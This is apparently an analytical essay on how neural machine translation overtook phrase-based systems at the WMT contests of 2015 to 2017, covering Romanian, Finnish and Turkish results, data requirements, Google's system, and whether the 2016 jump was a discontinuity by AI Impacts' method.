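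The runner-up was AMU-UEDIN, a joint entry by Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań and the University of Edinburgh. *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Sennrich, 2016) describes how the team added Edinburgh's neural networks to a phrase-based system, each as one more feature hₘ in the weighted sum. The phrase table still supplies the phrases, and the networks estimate how probable each one is given the source sentence and the translation so far.

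The main difficulty was speed. A graphics card is efficient only if it scores many candidates at once, but a phrase-based search scores them one at a time. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues therefore changed the search:

1. The program extends its partial translations with new phrases, using only the ordinary features, and keeps the best 1,000.
2. The networks score all the phrases just added in one batch, and the program updates the totals.
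3. The program extends the partial translations again, using the updated totals.

This can discard a good partial translation before the networks have scored it, though keeping as many as 1,000 reduces the risk. The method was still slow. A later version translated about 5 words per second with three graphics cards, while the phrase-based system alone translated 40 on ordinary processors.

| BLEU | English to Russian | Russian to English |
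|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| Edinburgh neural, four networks | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Hybrid, as submitted | 25.3 | 29.1 |

The graphics cards had room for only two networks into Russian and three into English. Without the phrase-based system, the two networks into Russian scored 25.3 BLEU, the same as the hybrid, so the phrase-based system added nothing by that measure. The three networks into English scored 27.8 alone, and the phrase-based system added 1.3 points. Combining the two methods seems to have helped when they were about equally good, but not when one was much better.

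The judges' results fit this pattern. The hybrid tied with the purely neural system when translating into Russian (0.30 against 0.26) and was clearly ahead when translating into English (0.45 against 0.16). Crowd workers rated the hybrid's Russian-to-English translations higher for adequacy (73.3 against 71.1) but lower for fluency (72.2 against 74.3). The hybrid may have kept more of the meaning because a phrase-based search must translate every source word, while a neural decoder can skip some.

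### Romanian, Finnish and Turkish

Romanian and Turkish were new to the contest in 2016, and both had little parallel data. Two thirds of the 600,000 Romanian sentence pairs came from the European Parliament. Edinburgh's neural system still tied for first in both directions between Romanian and English.

In Romanian-to-English translation, Edinburgh's neural system scored 0.38 and ONLINE-B scored 0.58, but both had a rank range of 1–2. Edinburgh's phrase-based system was third with 0.10. Crowd workers rated Edinburgh's two systems almost equally for adequacy (71.2 and 71.0) but rated the neural one much higher for fluency (71.9 against 65.6), so the judges probably preferred it for its more fluent English.

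From English to Romanian, Edinburgh's neural system tied with an entry from the European projects QT21 and HimL that combined the outputs of several groups' systems. The combination included Edinburgh's neural models, so part of its success came from the same work. Edinburgh's phrase-based system was in the second cluster.

Finnish had about two million sentence pairs for training. Edinburgh's phrase-based system shared first place from Finnish to English, but no team entered a neural system there, so the result does not show that phrase-based translation was better. From English to Finnish, a neural system from Abu-MaTran, a European research project, shared first place. The project's phrase-based system and the neural system from New York and Montreal both placed in the sixth-to-eighth range.

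Turkish had even less data than Romanian. Bektaş, Yılmaz and colleagues (2016), in *TÜBİTAK SMT System Submissions for WMT 2016*, count 208,000 sentence pairs with 4.4 million English words. Turkish is also structured very differently from English. The verb usually comes last, and a single word such as "arkadaşlarına" can mean "to his friends".

Online services won both Turkish directions. From Turkish to English, the weakest of the three winners scored 0.56 and the best submitted system 0.21. It would be easy to take this as a failure of neural translation with little data, but hardly any of the entries used it:

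- Bektaş and colleagues combined phrase-based systems with hierarchical ones, whose phrases can contain gaps.
- Dvorkovich, Gubanov and Galinskaya (2016), in *Yandex School of Data Analysis approach to English-Turkish translation*, also built phrase-based systems. From Turkish to English, they used a small neural network to choose among the 100 best candidates, which added less than half a BLEU point.
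- Ding and colleagues entered phrase-based, syntax-based and hierarchical systems.
- The entries from PROMT and ParFDA were statistical.
- Carnegie Mellon's English-to-Turkish entry has no published description in the conference's list, so its method is unknown.

The online services could use any data they liked, which is a more likely reason for their wins. As far as the published descriptions show, no team entered a purely neural system for Turkish, so the results there do not count as a loss for neural translation.

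### How much data neural translation needed

*Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation (2016)* reported that a syntax-based system strongly outperformed a neural system with attention for four languages with little parallel data.

Koehn and Knowles measured how the gap between neural and phrase-based systems depended on the amount of training data. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on 385.7 million words and on successive halves of that, down to about 0.4 million. With the least data, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system moved ahead somewhere between 15 and 24 million words, and with all the data it led 31.1 to 28.4. Giving the phrase-based system a much larger language model cut the lead to 0.7 points.

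With the least training data, the neural system produced fluent output that was unrelated to the source. For example, it translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that meant "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

Romanian had roughly 15 million words of parallel text, close to the point where Koehn and Knowles's two curves cross. From Romanian to English, Edinburgh's neural system scored only slightly below its phrase-based one on BLEU, which loosely fits that crossing point. But the judges preferred the neural system, so a crossing point based on BLEU may overstate how much data neural translation needs before people prefer it. The comparison is rough because Edinburgh's system also trained on back-translated text, which Koehn and Knowles did not use.

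Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, likewise found that statistical translation was the best option when data were scarce. But Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, objected that such comparisons used neural settings meant for large datasets. They repeated the test on German-to-English TED talks, without giving either kind of system extra monolingual text.

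| BLEU, German to English | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, settings close to Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Neural, tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 |

With 100,000 words, general improvements to the network and its training raised the neural score from 0 to 7.2. Cutting the vocabulary from 14,000 word pieces to 2,000 added 4.9 points, since a network cannot learn much about a piece that appears only a few times. Much heavier dropout added another 3.4. The tuned system also beat the phrase-based one at translating Korean to English, by 10.4 to 6.6.

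The tuned system's lead at 100,000 words was small, and both translations were poor. At 3.2 million words, less text than the Turkish teams had in 2016, it was 6 points ahead. Neural translation might therefore have beaten the submitted Turkish systems, but some of the techniques Sennrich and Zhang used dated from 2017, so a team in 2016 could not simply have done the same.

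## How fast the change came, and whether it was a discontinuity

At the 2015 contest, a purely neural system shared first place in one translation direction. By 2017, neural systems led in nearly all directions. The method changed quickly, but translations did not necessarily improve at an unusual rate. For 2016 to count as a discontinuity, that year's improvement must equal many years of progress at the earlier rate, and whether it does depends heavily on which earlier systems are used to calculate that rate.

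### The contests of 2015 to 2017

*Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) reports 68 entries from 24 institutions in ten translation directions. Montreal entered its neural system in five of them. From English to German, it tied for first with Edinburgh's syntax-based system. In the other four directions, it finished in the third or fourth cluster, each time below the phrase-based system that Edinburgh built with Johns Hopkins.

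| Contest | Translation directions | Purely neural system first or tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 1 |
| 2016 | 12 | 8 |
| 2017 | 14 | At least 12 |

The 2016 count includes Edinburgh's seven first places and the one Abu-MaTran shared from English to Finnish. For 2017, Sennrich and colleagues report that Edinburgh tied for first in 11 of the 12 directions it entered, all except English to German. The twelfth win is from English to Finnish, where judges ranked the entry described in *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) first. Edinburgh's 11 first places are among constrained entries only, so an online service may have done better in some of those directions.

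### Google's production system

In September 2016, a month after the Berlin conference, Google presented a neural system for its own translation service. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote that neural translation had been held back in practice because the networks were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. With very large training sets, the networks had also been less accurate than phrase-based systems.

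Google's network was an encoder-decoder with attention, like Edinburgh's, but much deeper, with eight layers in both the encoder and the decoder. It split words into pieces by a method similar to BPE. When choosing among candidate translations, the program penalised those that seemed to skip source words. Google usually trained about ten copies of the network in parallel, each spread over eight graphics cards, for a total of about 80 cards. Edinburgh's group had four cards in 2015.

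In side-by-side comparisons, human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in the output of Google's neural system than in that of its phrase-based system. The languages were French, Spanish and Chinese, each paired with English. Earlier research had lacked a direct test against a commercial phrase-based system. But the test sentences were simple and stood alone, so the figure may not hold for longer or harder text.

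### Who switched by 2017

Of the 26 papers describing entries to the 2017 news task, 11 have "neural" or "NMT" in the title, and only one is explicitly about a rule-based system. Other teams used neural networks without saying so in their titles. Gwinnup, Anderson and colleagues (2017), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried several of the new neural toolkits. Systran, which had long supplied rule-based translation, entered the engines described in *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (2017).

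The older methods had not quite disappeared by 2017. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017) describes a mixture of phrase-based, syntax-based and neural systems. For English to Turkish and English to Finnish, the JHU team used neural networks to rescore the output of phrase-based systems. Even Edinburgh used phrase-based systems to back-translate text for Latvian, because these scored higher than its first neural systems, which were trained only on parallel data.

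Almost no teams had tried neural translation for Turkish in 2016, but there were now strong neural entries. Edinburgh tied for first among constrained entries in both directions. It had about 200,000 sentence pairs, roughly as many as the 2016 teams, and added about 400,000 monolingual sentences in each target language. It used each of these sentences twice, with a back-translation as the source and with an exact copy as the source. Adding the copies raised English-to-Turkish BLEU on the 2016 test set from 13.2 to 13.8.

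The best English-to-Turkish entry in 2016 scored 9.8 BLEU on that test set. Edinburgh's final 2017 system reached 16.1, though it finished training after the deadline and was somewhat better than the version the team had submitted. The two scores may come from slightly different scoring programs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of six points. *LIUM Machine Translation Systems for WMT17 News Translation Task* (2017) reports a neural English-to-Turkish system from the French laboratory LIUM, also finished after the deadline, that beat the best entry by 1.6 BLEU. Neural networks could evidently learn to translate Turkish from so little parallel text, at least with the methods of 2017.

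### Scores on one test set

The contest's test set changes every year, so BLEU scores from different contests are not comparable. Sennrich avoids this problem by giving scores for each year's English-to-German systems on the 2013 test set. Sennrich's chart covers phrase-based and neural systems, and the table adds Edinburgh's syntax-based systems.

| BLEU, English to German | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
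|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Edinburgh entered no neural system in 2015, so the neural score for that year is presumably Montreal's.

In 2015, the syntax-based system overtook the phrase-based one. Human judges agreed, placing Edinburgh's syntax-based system in the first cluster and its phrase-based system in the fifth. The neural system trailed the best statistical system by 3.1 points in 2015 and led it by 2.6 points in 2016.

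Neural systems kept improving after that. In the six directions that Edinburgh entered in both 2016 and 2017, its scores on the 2016 test set rose by an average of 2.4 points, with gains ranging from 0.9 (English to Czech) to 4.2 (Czech to English). Much of the gain came from deeper networks and ensembles of separately trained networks. A single network's accuracy on the test of ambiguous German nouns such as "Schläger" also rose, from 83.5% to 86.7%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to human performance.

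### Measuring the jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived compared with the previous trend:

years early = (new score − last score) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last score

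Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth more. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

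The group chose 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. The 38 did not include translation. Two of them concerned AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image labelling, and neither had a jump of that size.

Image labelling is a similar case. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged that this win, often described as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of the contest's previous trend, which was very short.

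The calculation below applies AI Impacts' method to the English-to-German scores above, using the gains from 2013 to 2015 as the earlier trend. AI Impacts did not do this calculation.

| | Best statistical system each year | Phrase-based systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2013 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Score in 2015 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Gain per year | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Jump to the neural score of 24.7 in 2016 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
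| Jump in years of earlier progress | 3.2 | 15.6 |
| Years early | 2.2 | 14.6 |

The neural system arrived about two years ahead of the trend for the best earlier systems, far below the threshold for a discontinuity. It was almost 15 years ahead of the trend for phrase-based systems alone, which is a moderate discontinuity. Leaving out the syntax-based systems increases the lead because it makes the jump larger and earlier progress look slower. The slower rate has the larger effect, since it is less than a third of the rate with syntax-based systems included.

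The best-system series is better for measuring how fast translation improved. AI Impacts usually tracks a record regardless of the technology behind it. For example, it compared the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic with the fastest ships. The phrase-based series measures only how far neural translation surpassed one method.

The larger figure is also fragile. If the phrase-based trend includes the 2016 score of 21.5, the yearly gain becomes 0.4 and the neural system is less than nine years ahead of the trend, which is below the threshold. A few tenths of a BLEU point in one score can therefore determine whether the change counts as a discontinuity, and retraining the same system can easily change its score by that much. Grace notes that a departure from a short or noisy trend is less surprising, and this trend has only three points.

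The rate of 0.85 points a year may be too generous to statistical translation. Kenny (2018) writes in *Sustaining Disruption?* that it had already begun to plateau, and the best statistical score in the table rose by only 0.1 between 2015 and 2016. At that rate, the neural lead of 2.6 points in 2016 would equal 26 years of progress. But one year's change is too little to establish a trend. Sennrich and Haddow, who built the syntax-based system of 2015, also helped build the neural one, so the slow statistical progress in 2016 may partly reflect where researchers were spending their time.

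None of these choices produces a jump close to 100 years. The most defensible one gives about two.

### Arguments for and against a break

The main evidence for a break is how completely one method replaced another. Researchers had spent more than a decade refining phrase-based systems, and within two contests most of the leading entries no longer used them. The later move to large language models, as in the 2026 entry by Monz's team, was a smaller change of method, because those models are also neural networks that produce text one piece at a time.

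Google's result also supports this side. It comes from human raters instead of BLEU, and a service that replaces its phrase-based system gives its users the whole improvement at once. However, Wu and colleagues' comparison does not include how fast the phrase-based system had been improving on the same measure, so it is unknown how many years of earlier progress a 60% cut in errors represents.

Kenny argues against describing the change as a disruption. In Clayton Christensen's business theory, a disruptive technology starts out worse by the usual measure but is cheaper or more convenient, so it first wins customers whom the established products ignore. A sustaining technology does better by the measure people already use. Kenny calls neural translation sustaining because it won recognition through higher BLEU scores, the measure researchers already used for statistical systems. This is a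 useful correction to some of the hype, but it does not settle the question of speed, since a sustaining technology can still bring a large jump.

Neural translation had also been catching up for some time before it took the lead. A record of the best scores doesn't show this, because a new method appears in it only after overtaking the old one. Grace describes the same effect for altitude records, where the trend bends when rockets pass everything else. With only one measurement a year, such a bend can look like a jump. Still, neural translation caught up quickly, as its scores in the table rose by 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016.

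The methods behind Edinburgh's success were public well before the contest. Sennrich and colleagues released their paper on BPE in August 2015 and their paper on back-translation that November. By then, an ensemble of four networks with back-translation scored 26.5 on the 2015 English-to-German test set, against 24.4 for the syntax-based system. Readers of the second paper therefore had reason to expect the result in Berlin. But this mainly moves the jump to an earlier date, since a lead of 2.1 points equals about two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.85 points a year, close to the 3.2 years calculated from the 2016 score.

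Another result could support a larger jump. Kenny cites a different 2015 contest, also from English to German, in which a neural system beat its statistical competitors by 5.3 BLEU. At the same rate, that would be about six years of progress, still short of ten. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

All of these calculations assume that every BLEU point is worth the same, which there is little reason to believe. A rise from 20 to 21 may mean more or less to a reader than a rise from 24 to 25. Wu and colleagues found that training their network directly to raise BLEU did raise it, but human raters saw no improvement. The official human rankings do not solve this problem. A TrueSkill score measures a system only against that year's competitors, so a score of 0.5 in 2016 does not show how the same system would have done in 2014.

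The series also covers only one direction and mostly one laboratory. English to German was the only direction in which Montreal's neural system came first in 2015, so the series may show neural translation at its best. For Romanian to English, where Edinburgh's phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score in 2016, the same calculation would show no jump.
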